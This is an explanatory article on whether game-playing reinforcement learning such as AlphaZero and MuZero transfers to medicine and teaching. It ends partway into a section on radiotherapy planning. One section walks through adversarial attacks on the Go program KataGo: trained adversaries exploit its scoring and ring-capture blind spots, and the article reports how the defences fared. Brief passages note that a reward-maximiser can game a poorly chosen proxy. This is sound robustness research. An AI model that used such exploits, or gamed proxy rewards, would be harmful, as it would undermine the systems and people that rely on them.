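# Does game-playing reinforcement learning transfer to education and healthcare? The evidence and where it fails

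## How game-playing programs learn, and what would count as transfer

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns which actions earn the highest total reward, either by trying them or by studying records of them. The reward is a number that the designers choose to represent success, such as a won game, a patient's survival or an exam score. Board games made the method famous. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go by four games to one, according to Fast Company Middle East. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in late 2017, started with only the rules of Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) and beat a world-champion program in each.

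Doctors and teachers also make decisions in sequence and learn the results late. A doctor sets a dose, sees how the patient responds and sets the next one. A teacher picks an exercise, reads the answer and picks another, and the exam comes months later. These problems have the same formal structure as a game of chess, and researchers have tried to solve them with the same methods. How well the methods transfer depends on what the game programs needed in order to learn.

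### States, actions and rewards

A *state* is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. In chess, it includes the position of the pieces, whose turn it is, which castling moves remain legal and how often the position has occurred. An *action* is a legal move. The *reward* is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, given only when the game ends. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The *value* of a state is the total reward a player can expect from that point on.

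Value matters because the reward comes late. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding the field, used chess to explain this in Patel's 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*. Taking an opponent's piece does not win the game, but it raises the predicted outcome, and that rise reinforces the move that led to the capture. The program can therefore learn from a single move before the game ends.

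Suppose a 60-year-old man with high blood pressure visits a clinic every three months. The state is his latest reading, his current drugs, his kidney function and his past reactions to treatment. The actions are keeping the dose the same, raising it or adding a second drug. The reward might be 1 for every quarter that passes without a stroke, a heart attack or a serious side effect. The policy is the clinic's treatment rule, and the value of his state is the number of such quarters he can expect.

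A *Markov decision process* (MDP) puts these pieces into one mathematical object: a set of states, a set of actions, the chance T(s′|s,a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, and the reward R(s,a). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, whatever path led there. For the best possible policy, the value of a state satisfies

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s,a) + γ · Σ T(s′|s,a) · V(s′) ]

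where the sum runs over all possible next states and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Some invented figures show how it works, with γ at 1. Suppose the man can expect 40 good quarters once his pressure is under control and 30 while it stays high. Raising the dose brings control with probability 0.6, so its value is 1 + 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 30 = 37. Leaving the dose alone brings control with probability 0.2 and is worth 1 + 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 30 = 33. The best policy raises the dose.

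The arithmetic is the same for chess and for the clinic, but T comes from different sources. The rules of chess determine the next position exactly, while in the clinic somebody has to estimate the 0.6 and the 0.2 from other patients.

Another difficulty in the clinic is that a high reading doesn't show whether the drug is too weak or the man has stopped taking it. A decision problem with a hidden state is a *partially observable* MDP, or POMDP. The decision-maker sees only an observation and has to work with probabilities for the states behind it. Suppose the doctor thinks it 70 per cent likely that the man takes his tablets. Suppose also that high readings turn up in 20 per cent of visits by patients who take their tablets and 80 per cent of visits by patients who don't. After one high reading, Bayes' rule lowers the 70 per cent to (0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8), or about 37 per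 cent. The best action may now be one that only gathers information, such as counting the tablets left in the box. Chess players never need such an action, because both see the whole board.

### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaGo first learned which moves are plausible from games between human experts, then played hundreds of thousands of games against itself (Hassabis, 2026). Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, gives this account in *From games to biology and beyond*, an essay written for the tenth anniversary of AlphaGo's match in Seoul. The next version, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and started from random play. It still relied on some features specific to Go, such as the equivalence of rotated or mirrored board positions. AlphaZero dropped these too, because chess pawns move only forwards and a mirrored chess position is not generally equivalent.

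*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a position and gives a probability for each possible move, which serves as a first guess at which moves are worth considering. It also estimates the final result of the game. If we ignore draws, this estimate is the chance of winning, expressed on a different scale.

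The search then looks ahead. Before each move in training, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations, each of which follows one line of play from the current position into the future. At every position along the line, the program picks the move with the highest score on this formula:

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q(s,a) is the average result of the simulations that have tried move a so far. P(s,a) is the probability that the network gave the move at the start. N(s) counts the earlier simulations that chose a move from this position, and N(s,a) counts those that chose move a. The constant c sets the weight of the second term, a bonus for moves to which the network gave a high probability and which the search has seldom tried. The bonus shrinks each time the search tries the move.

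In this example, the search has run 100 simulations from a position with three candidate moves. Q ranges from 0 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), and c is 1.25.

| Move | Average result Q | Network's probability P | Visits N(s,a) | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.50 | 70 | 0.088 | 0.688 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.30 | 25 | 0.144 | 0.694 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.20 | 5 | 0.417 | 0.817 |

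For move C the bonus is 1.25 × 0.20 × 10 / 6, or 0.417. Move C has the worst average but still gets the next simulation, because five visits are too few to rule it out. If that simulation returns 0.30, C's average falls to 0.383 and its bonus to 0.359, but its score of 0.742 is still the highest. A second 0.30 lowers the score to 0.687, so the search tries move B next, which now scores 0.696.

When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the search, the network estimates its value, and the program includes that estimate in the average for each move that led there. After 800 simulations, AlphaZero chooses its real move. During training, it picks each move with a probability proportional to how often the simulations tried it, which keeps some variety in the games. In matches, it plays the move they tried most often.

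The last step is to retrain the network. If the search divided its 800 visits among the three moves as 560, 200 and 40, it produces move probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, compared with the network's initial 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. Training adjusts the network so that its initial probabilities are closer to those from the search. It also compares the predicted result v with the actual result z, each on a scale from −1 to +1. If the network valued a position at 0.2 and the player went on to win, the squared error is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64, and training changes the network's parameters to reduce it. The improved network makes the next search better, which in turn produces better training targets. *Self-play*, in which the program plays both sides, allows this process to repeat without outside data and always provides an opponent of equal strength.

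The loop starts from a network with random parameters, so the first games are close to random. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate games and 64 more to train the network. A fuller evaluation a year later, *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), reports training times of about 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go. The finished program played 1,000 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, and won 155, lost six and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second in chess, against some 60 million for Stockfish, but the network had learned which lines to ignore.

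### MuZero and the learned model

AlphaZero needs the rules at every step of its search, to know which moves are legal, which position follows and whether the game is over. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) points out that needing known rules or an accurate simulator keeps such planning methods out of fields such as robotics and industrial control. The program it introduces, MuZero, instead learns a substitute for the rules from its own play.

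MuZero uses one network to turn the current observation, a board or a screen from an Atari video game, into a list of numbers called a hidden state. A second network takes a hidden state and an imagined action and predicts the next hidden state and the reward. From each hidden state, a third network predicts move probabilities and a value, the same outputs as in AlphaZero. The search runs entirely inside this learned model. Because MuZero is trained only to predict rewards, values and moves accurately, the hidden state does not have to resemble a board, and the model can leave out anything that doesn't affect the decision.

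MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly exceeded it at Go, and set a new record for average performance across 57 Atari games. It looks more relevant than AlphaZero to medicine and teaching, where nobody can write down the rules. Longer searches kept improving MuZero's play at Go, but on Atari the gains stopped at around 100 simulations per move, and Schrittwieser and colleagues suspected that the learned model was less accurate there. The model was also deterministic, predicting one outcome per action. The researchers left chance events to later work and excluded games with hidden cards, such as poker, but a patient's response to a drug involves both chance and hidden information.

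MuZero did not need a description of the rules, but it still had to learn its model by playing the real game, which returned the true result of every move. A version designed to learn from less play used 200 million frames of each Atari game, or about 38 days of continuous play at 60 frames a second. The main version used a hundred times as much.

### What the recipe relies on

AlphaZero was given the exact rules of its games, and MuZero learned from a running game that always applied them correctly, so both had the true result of every move played. A program that plans a patient's treatment has to estimate how blood pressure will respond to a change of dose, and the errors in those estimates accumulate when it searches twenty steps ahead.

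They also had a fully visible state, which is true of board games and few other things. RL programs have mastered some games with hidden information, such as poker and Stratego, but using different algorithms from AlphaZero's. In those games, too, the rules specify exactly what is hidden and which arrangements of cards or pieces are possible.

The score in these games was also beyond dispute, because the player wants to win and the rules determine who has won. A clinic has to decide how many dizzy spells equal one stroke avoided, and a school has to decide whether the exam measures what it hoped to teach. A program that maximises a number will raise it even if that number was a poor choice.

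Finally, AlphaZero could lose training games without harming anyone, because it played against itself. Hassabis told Fast Company Middle East that games are "a microcosm of something important in real life" that people can practise many times. A hospital can't let a program start by choosing doses at random, because that could harm patients.

Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero trained on 44 million games of chess, 24 million of shogi and 21 million of Go. The chess training took nine hours, which is well over a thousand games a second. A typical study of patients or students covers a few thousand people, and each person's result may take weeks or months. At 4,000 people per study, it would take 11,000 studies to have one person for each of AlphaZero's chess games. This shows the scale of the problem for anyone who hopes to copy the whole method, but the comparison is somewhat unfair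 to medicine and teaching, because a program that only chooses among three reminder messages has far less to learn than one that starts chess from random moves.

Researchers who can't let a program practise on people have two substitutes. They can build a *simulator*, which predicts what would happen after any action, and let the program practise on that. Or they can use *offline RL*, which learns a policy only from past records. Each step in the records contains a patient's state, what the doctor did, the reward that followed and the next state. From many steps, the program estimates the value of each action in each state and recommends the action with the highest estimate.

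Offline RL is weakest at judging actions that doctors never took. AlphaZero can try an unusual move and correct its estimate if the move fails. An offline learner that overestimates an untried drug combination can't test it to correct the error. Because the learner always picks the action with the highest estimated value, it tends to pick actions it has overestimated. The missing data also makes the finished policy hard to assess, since researchers must judge it from records of decisions it didn't make (off-policy evaluation).

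### Three meanings of transfer

"Transfer" from games to hospitals and schools can mean different things, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

In the most literal sense, transfer means reusing a trained network, such as applying the weights AlphaZero learned from chess to another task. AlphaZero isn't an example of this, because Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game. Its chess network takes in the board as a stack of 119 grids, each 8 × 8, and assigns probabilities to 4,672 conceivable moves. It has no input for a blood pressure or output for a dose, so an engineer would have to replace both ends, and what remained might not be useful for the new task. In their 2018 account, Silver and colleagues also concede that AI systems can master a skill to a very high standard while "often failing when presented with even slightly modified tasks".

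Transfer can also mean, more loosely, reusing the algorithm. Some or all of the network, search and self-play loop are applied to a new problem from scratch, without anything learned from chess. AlphaZero demonstrated this kind of transfer across three games with nearly identical settings. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on RL and games, calls it the first program to show that one program can be both general and strong, whereas earlier champions at chess and shogi depended on methods specific to each game. A hospital that trains an AlphaZero-style search on treatment plans is testing this kind of transfer. Success would support the method but would not show whether skill at Go is useful in medicine.

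The third meaning of transfer is that a policy learned in one place works in another. A policy learned from one hospital's records may not work at a hospital where the patients are older or the laboratory measures different things, and one learned in one school may not work in a school that uses a different textbook. Chess doesn't raise this question, because its rules are the same everywhere. This may be the most practical of the three meanings for anyone who wants to use a learned policy, and it can be tested by trying the policy, unchanged, at a second site.

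Patel raised the question of literal reuse with Sutton, citing the philosopher Toby Ord's point that MuZero was a general framework for training specialists, each confined to one game. Sutton replied that the designers had never set out to build one agent for all the games, and that the underlying idea "is totally general". He preferred to speak of transfer between states, meaning that training on one situation improves behaviour in another, and said, "We're not seeing transfer anywhere." Where networks do generalise well, he said, researchers have found by trial and error a representation that works, and the training method does nothing to favour good generalisation over bad.

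### The case for generality

Hassabis holds that AlphaGo's methods were general from the start. In his March 2026 essay he writes that he knew as soon as AlphaGo won the Seoul match that "the technology was ready to be applied to our real goal", scientific discovery. He calls AlphaProof AlphaGo's most direct descendant. It combines a language model with AlphaZero's learning and search, and reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He also lists AlphaEvolve, which searches through computer code for better algorithms and found a new way to multiply matrices. He credits AlphaGo with showing that AI could handle the huge number of possibilities in protein folding, the problem that DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 solved in 2020.

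These cases support reusing the algorithm, and AlphaProof is the clearest example. A formal proof system has exact rules and can verify unambiguously whether a proof is correct, so mathematics meets the same conditions as chess. Hassabis expects the techniques to go further when combined with models of the physical world, and he names medicine among the fields that general AI would advance. His examples of what AlphaGo's approach has already done come from science, mathematics and computing, and include no trial with patients or students.

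Silver and Sutton (2025) make a more developed argument in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero. He and Sutton concede that the agents of the game era "did not leap the gap" from simulated problems with one precise reward to open-ended problems with many vague ones. AI research then turned to language models trained on human writing, which handle a wide variety of tasks. But Silver and Sutton argue that a system that imitates people, or learns from people's opinions of its answers, can't discover what those people don't know. They want to recover AlphaZero's ability to discover things for itself while keeping the breadth of language models.

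They propose to do this with agents that act in the real world, observe the consequences over months or years, and learn continually from them. The agents' rewards, which they call *grounded*, come from measurements of what happened, whereas present systems often rely on an expert's judgement of whether the advice looked good.

Health and education are among their main examples. A health agent connected to a person's wearables could follow sleep, activity and diet over many months and adjust its guidance to the trends. Its reward could combine resting heart rate, sleep duration and activity levels. It could also learn a model of the person to predict how heart rate or sleep would change if it recommended a local gym or a health podcast. An education agent could follow someone learning a language, identify gaps in their knowledge and adapt its teaching over months or years, with exam results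 as the reward.

Silver and Sutton anticipate the objection that heart rate and exam results are only proxies for health and education. They propose a reward that adapts. A network would choose and weigh measurements to suit the user's stated goal, and the user's reports of satisfaction or distress would correct it over time. A small amount of human feedback would then steer a large amount of learning from measurements. They admit that this doesn't guarantee the reward will match what people want, and that experience in the physical world takes time, citing the trials a new drug still has to go through. The essay sets out a research programme and reports no experiment with a health or education agent. Silver and Sutton count on "appropriately chosen algorithms" to supply what the game programs lacked.

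### The case against

Singla, Rafferty and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Education*, give the objection in its most specific form. Their overview grew out of a workshop for people who want RL to work in education, and it is more of a list of things to fix than an attack. They observe that the most impressive uses of RL had so far been limited to games, and name five obstacles to applying the standard methods to teaching:

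- Researchers lack simulators in which to train. An RL program typically needs millions of practice episodes, and in 2021 no realistic simulated student existed to provide them.
- The state is very large, and often has no natural limit. A student's history of answers grows with every exercise, and in open-ended work such as programming the possible answers are endless.
- The program can't observe the part of the state that matters most, which is what the student knows. It has to infer this from answers, as in the POMDP of the blood pressure clinic.
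- Outcomes arrive late and are noisy. An exam months later reflects the lessons, but also the student's sleep, family and luck.
- A policy that teaches real children has to be robust, fair and open to inspection. Nobody asks this of a chess program.

All five have close parallels in medicine. More data or a better algorithm could in principle ease the first four, but the last differs in kind, because a policy can earn a high reward and still be unfair or hard to inspect. In response, Singla and colleagues suggest using theories of teaching to narrow the choice of policies before learning starts, applying offline RL to historical student data, and using simpler algorithms that compare a few versions of a lesson and send more students to the one that works better. These proposals give up large parts of AlphaZero's method so that they can work with little data.

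Sutton himself and his former student Khurram Javed raise a more sweeping objection, which they call the *big world hypothesis*. Javed's version, as summarised for a seminar by the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii, 2023), is that for many problems the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent can't represent the best policy or the true values. It can only hold an approximation that suits the part of the world it is in. Sutton and Javed founded a company, Oak Lab, on this idea in 2026. According to Sequoia Capital's podcast page *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), they conclude that the world is larger than any simulator or agent, so an agent must keep updating its approximations as it goes.

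On the podcast, Sutton attacked training AI on artificial data. "The world is infinitely complex, and any simulation of it is like, microscopic," he said, as quoted in The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix ...* (2026). He also said, "There's no way we can have synthetic data for other people's minds." If he is right, a simulated student will always leave out something about real students, and a policy that does well in the simulation may be exploiting that omission. In the interview with Patel, he had argued that success at mathematics does not show that the same approach will work elsewhere, because a program can compute the consequences of a mathematical step, while "the empirical world has to be learned".

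Sutton can be cited on both sides of the question without contradiction, because he thinks that learning by trial and error is general but that a simulator can't stand in for the real world. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts the big world hypothesis with the *platonic representation hypothesis* of Huh and colleagues, which is more hopeful about simulators. On the paper's reading of the second hypothesis, large learned models of the world may converge on the process that generates what we observe, and an agent trained inside such a model would then work in reality without further practice. The Next Web notes that Sutton's objection is weakest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer.

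For hospitals and schools, the disagreement affects how a program can be trained. If simulators of patients and students can become good enough, the program can fail millions of times inside a computer, as AlphaZero did. Otherwise, it has to learn from records of what doctors and teachers already do, or from a few real people at a time, where each mistake affects a patient or student.

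## How far skill learned in games carries beyond the game

Even among board games, DeepMind trained a new network for each game. *Learning to Play* notes that a network trained on shogi can't play Go well.

DeepMind could quickly train AlphaZero from scratch for each game because the program got all the practice it needed by playing itself under the game's rules. It overtook Elmo, the champion shogi program, in less than two hours and Stockfish, a chess program, in four. Silver and colleagues did not report testing whether a network trained on chess would learn shogi faster than a random one, so their results show that AlphaZero didn't need transfer between related games but don't rule it out. A hospital would find it much harder to start from scratch for every disease if it had to collect data from new patients each time.

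### Blind spots in superhuman Go programs

Skill can also fail to carry over from one position to another within the same game. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for such failures in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does. They trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo.

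The adversary played its training games against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. AlphaZero's search chooses the opponent's moves the same way it chooses its own. The adversary's search used KataGo's network to choose KataGo's moves, so it could find moves that worked against KataGo even if they were bad against anyone else. The adversary could get KataGo's response to any position but had no access to the network's parameters. A program that starts from random play would almost always lose to KataGo, so the researchers matched the adversary first with old, weak versions, then with stronger ones, and finally with versions that searched further ahead.

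The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search, by exploiting the scoring rules. A game of Go ends when both players pass. The adversary left some stones inside KataGo's territory, KataGo passed without capturing them, and under the computer rules in use, that territory earned no points. Wang and colleagues then forbade KataGo to pass until passing could no longer change the result, and trained the adversary again.

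The new adversary found a weakness in KataGo's play itself. It drew KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, and then captured the whole ring. A human player would see the danger and avoid it. KataGo's network put its own chance of winning at over 99 per cent for most of the game, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. Letting KataGo search further ahead reduced the problem but did not remove it:

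| KataGo's simulations per move | Games played | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None (network alone) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 simulations. The adversary needed about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its strategy from its games and then, without a computer's help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server more than 90 per cent of the time. The adversary also won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had not trained against.

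KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from ring positions. The original adversary then lost all 50 games against a version that used only 32 simulations per move. After further training, however, it won 47 per cent of its games against the same network at 4,096 simulations. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, went on to examine three defences:

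- **More ring positions in training.** KataGo's developer kept adding examples, but a new adversary won 56 per cent of its games against the version of May 2024, even at 65,536 simulations. Another adversary beat the version of December 2023 in 91 per cent of games at 512 simulations, using an unrelated trick. KataGo gave away two stones for no benefit, and the rule against repeating a position then stopped it from recapturing.
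- **Nine rounds of attack and defence.** The researchers trained KataGo and an adversary against each other in turn. The final KataGo usually beat the adversaries from earlier rounds, but a freshly trained one won 81 per cent of its games at 512 simulations, with less than 5 per cent of KataGo's training compute. At 4,096 simulations, it won only 4 per cent, so this defence did make attacks harder.
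- **A different kind of network.** KataGo's network builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring areas, which might explain why it misjudged large rings. The researchers trained a Go program with a transformer, a design without that restriction. An adversary still won 78 per cent of its games at 65,536 simulations.

Humans find the new rings similar to the old ones and no harder to defend against. The networks seem to have learned to handle particular rings but not the danger that rings pose in general. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that plays only copies of itself has little incentive to explore positions that both sides avoid.

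Patients don't search for a program's weaknesses, so these win rates can't predict how often a treatment policy would fail. But a policy could fail for the same reason, because a patient with an unusual combination of illnesses may differ as much from the training records as the rings did from KataGo's self-play games. A doctor would not see this risk in the program's good average results, and might not see it in the program's own estimate of success either.

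### Language models that practise on games

Researchers can train a language model on games with RL and then test the same network on other tasks, because a board position, an algebra problem and a medical question can all be written as text. Unlike AlphaZero, the model has already learned from a vast amount of human writing before its first game.

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained a model by having it play both sides of three small games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a betting game with three cards) and a negotiation over resources. The model wrote out its reasoning before each move. The winning side received +1 and the losing side −1, and training made responses that led to wins more likely. To correct for the advantage of moving first, the researchers subtracted the average result for the player's position. If the first player has averaged +0.4, a win for that player counts as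 0.6 and a loss as −1.4. Without this correction, the model stopped writing out its reasoning and its mathematics score fell from 35 to 12 per cent.

The tests were six sets of mathematics problems, a set of graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) and a collection of questions from many subjects (MMLU-Pro). For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained other copies to imitate 25,000 winning games by Qwen3-32B, a larger model. The average scores, in per cent, were:

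| Model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play beat imitation for every model, but it needed an opponent that improved. Training collapsed against an opponent that moved at random, and gains levelled off against a fixed Gemini model once the learner had found ways to exploit it. The large gains came from base models, which have little or no training in following instructions. Llama-Instruct, which has had such training, gained 2.0 points, and the DeepSeek model, which had already learned to reason at length, gained 1.4. The assistants people use have had both kinds of training, so these smaller gains are a better guide to how much games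 would improve them.

Playing tic-tac-toe may help a model with algebra by teaching it habits of reasoning that apply to both. Liu and colleagues used another model, GPT-4.1, to look for such habits in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, it found case-by-case analysis in 72 per cent of the games and 71 per cent of the solutions. It found calculations of expected value in 78 per cent of the games but only 28 per cent of the solutions. These results are consistent with habits carrying over, but they don't prove that those habits raised the scores.

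In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, on two video games. In Snake, it had to name the best and worst next moves, and in a rotation puzzle, it had to tell whether an object had turned by 90 or 180 degrees. The largest gain was on arithmetic and spatial questions about scenes made of blocks, the test that most resembles the games, where the average score rose from 54.9 to 81.7 per cent. The average also rose from 44.8 to 57.1 per cent on geometry and from 47.7 to 50.6 on mathematics questions with pictures, but only from 45.7 to 47.7 on university-level questions from many disciplines.

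The 2026 studies used more games and added comparisons. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on 100 games drawn as grids of text symbols. The trained model scored 63.5 per cent on problems from Reasoning Gym, a collection of reasoning tasks outside the games, which was higher than the original model and versions trained by RL on mathematics or on code. *SPIRAL*'s reward reinforces any reasoning that wins, including tricks that work in only one game. To address this, *STRATAGEM* (2026) favours games in which the model's reasoning seems abstract enough to apply elsewhere, and it produced gains in mathematics, general reasoning and code.

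Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GameSmith*, provide the most informative controls. They had a language model write 26 new games, and a second model write each game again from its rules as a check on the code. Qwen3-32B then played these games and *SPIRAL*'s three against itself, and smaller models learned to imitate its reasoning and moves. Other copies imitated the same teacher on *SPIRAL*'s games alone, on ordinary problems in logic, spatial reasoning and mathematics, or on the new games with the reasoning deleted. Each copy trained on the same amount of text. The averages over 13 benchmarks, in per cent, were:

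| Model | Before | Games without reasoning | Ordinary problems | *SPIRAL*'s games | Larger set of games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 28.8 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 13.3 | 67.2 | 68.4 | 70.3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 8.4 | 53.7 | 42.7 | 47.9 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 17.7 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 65.1 |

These results come from imitation. Reinforcement learning through self-play then added between 0.3 and 2.8 points for the models trained on the larger set of games.

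### What produces the gains

The *GameSmith* results suggest that most of the improvement comes from imitating a stronger model's reasoning, whatever the subject. Qwen3-4B-Base gained 17.0 points from the larger set of games and 15.3 from ordinary problems. Games beat ordinary problems by about two to three points on three of the models, but Mistral did 5.8 points worse with games. Games do have a practical advantage, because a program can generate them without limit and score them automatically, whereas the ordinary problems came from eight datasets with known answers. Li and colleagues also raised the average from 59.1 to 63.5 per cent by using more varied games, going from four families to 23 with the same amount of training.

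Formatting is another possible explanation. A base model may contain the knowledge needed to answer a question but fail to give the answer in a form the test accepts, and any RL that rewards properly finished answers could correct this. That would help explain why base models gained so much more than Llama-Instruct. Qwen3-4B-Base also gained 11.3 points on MMLU-Pro. Since tic-tac-toe teaches no law or chemistry, the training must have changed how the model used what it had already learned. The MMLU-Pro comparison isn't exact, because the base model had worked examples in its prompt and the trained one did not.

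Experiments that isolate formatting suggest that it does not produce the gains on its own. When Xie and colleagues repeated the Snake training with random moves marked as correct, the average score over three groups of benchmarks was 49.4 per cent, compared with 49.1 before training and 62.3 with the true labels. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) similarly reports that, for logic proofs, rewarding the format alone did not reproduce the gains from rewarding correct answers. *GameSmith*'s test without reasoning is weaker evidence because it taught the models to answer without thinking, which would lower their scores whatever the format.

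The effect of longer reasoning is harder to separate from the effect of the games. In the Snake experiments, instructions on how to reason lengthened the model's responses and raised the average from 59.5 to 62.3 per cent. In *SPIRAL*, when training collapsed without the correction for seats, the mathematics score fell as the written reasoning disappeared. Both results suggest that the models may partly have learned to work for longer before answering. That would still be useful transfer, but it would have little to do with strategy, and a model that already reasons at length would gain less from it.

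A model can also improve at a game without learning much that is general. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) used RL to train small models to play tic-tac-toe. Formatting did not explain the improvement here either, since untrained models forced to use the right format found the best move in at most 8 per cent of positions, against 27 to 76 per cent for the trained ones. But the best model's accuracy fell from 73 to 44 per cent when the researchers drew the board in text characters instead of describing it in sentences. On boards that were rotations or mirror images of each other, the models chose matching moves only about 57 per cent of the time.

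Nagar and Tan also showed the models boards that can't occur in a real game. The models' internal representations perfectly separated these from legal boards, but the models still chose moves as usual. KataGo played with a similar lack of caution in the ring positions. Neither result settles how far such training can reach, and *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a study of models trained on mathematics and code, describes the question as still debated.

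### Medicine and teaching

None of these studies reports a separate score for a game-trained model on a medical or teaching benchmark. The closest is MMMU, the university-level test that Xie and colleagues used, which includes health and medicine as one of its six areas. The overall score rose from 54.3 to 58.0 per cent, but the main results don't break it down by area, so the medical questions may have contributed nothing to the rise. *CasePlay* (2026) applies self-play to medical reasoning, but its model trains on questions generated from case reports, not on games.

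Training on games may help less in medicine than in mathematics, because medicine depends more on facts that games don't teach, such as the side effects of drugs. In *GameSmith*, Qwen3-4B-Base gained 28.5 points on logical reasoning from the larger set of games, but only 6.7 on tests of knowledge.

Even a large gain on a medical exam would not show that a model treats patients better. An exam question supplies the relevant facts and has a known answer. A doctor seeing the man with high blood pressure from the previous section has a high reading but does not know whether he takes his tablets. The doctor has to decide what to find out, choose a treatment, and revise the plan three months later based on how he responds. Suppose a model's exam score rises from 70 to 80 out of 100 because it gets ten more questions about rare diagnoses right. That improvement would not help it choose this man's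 dose, because his diagnosis is already known. The score also counts all mistakes equally, although one wrong answer might give a patient a week of dizziness and another might cause a stroke.

The gap is at least as wide in teaching. A model that solves more equations may be no better at judging why a student got one wrong, or whether to give a hint or wait. It might teach worse if it gives the solution too readily. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they relied mainly on academic benchmarks, which measure formal and scientific reasoning. To show that a model makes better decisions, researchers would have to compare how patients or students fare under its choices and under the usual ones.

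## Radiotherapy planning with tree search

Radiotherapy treats cancer by aiming radiation at a tumour from several directions. The beams overlap in the tumour, so the healthy tissue around it receives a smaller dose. More than half of cancer patients have radiotherapy at some point, according to Chow's May 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence in radiation treatment planning*. Before treatment, a planner chooses the angles of the beams and the strength of each part of each beam, trying to give the tumour the prescribed dose and the nearby organs as little as possible.

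Few medical problems are as much like a board game as radiotherapy planning. Physics software can compute the dose from any candidate plan, so a program can test thousands of plans without exposing a patient to radiation. The same plan always gives the same computed dose, and the program has access to the whole scan.

### How software scores a plan

The software divides the scan into small cubes called voxels and each beam into narrow beamlets. If x_j is the intensity of beamlet j, and D_ij is the dose that one unit of it delivers to voxel i, the total dose in voxel i is

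d_i = Σ_j D_ij · x_j

*Patient-Specific Deep Reinforcement Learning for Automatic Replanning* (Madondo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard way to choose the intensities. The optimiser squares the gap between the actual and prescribed dose for the tumour, and the dose itself for each organ. It then multiplies each result by a weight and looks for the intensities that minimise the sum.

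The weights strongly affect the plan. In an invented example, a single beamlet delivers x gray (Gy, the unit of dose) to the tumour and half as much to the rectum. The prescribed tumour dose is 70 Gy. With a weight of 1 on the tumour and 0.2 on the rectum, the penalty is (x − 70)² + 0.2 · (x/2)², which is smallest when x is 66.7. The rectum then gets 33.3 Gy. If the planner raises the rectum's weight to 1, the best x falls to 56 and the rectum gets 28 Gy. Nobody can determine from the physics which plan is better. With many beamlets, the optimiser can often steer dose away from one organ, but some of it may end up in another.

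### Guided tree search for beam angles

This optimiser needs the beam angles in advance. With one candidate direction every two degrees, there are about 1.5 billion ways to choose five beams. An established method called column generation adds whichever beam looks best next, and can end up with a set that is good but not the best.

In 2020, researchers tried to beat column generation with a tree search guided by a neural network, the combination AlphaGo used. The state is the patient's anatomy, the weights on the organs and the beams chosen so far. Each action adds one beam. After the fifth beam, the optimiser finds the best intensities for those angles, and the reward depends on the remaining penalty.

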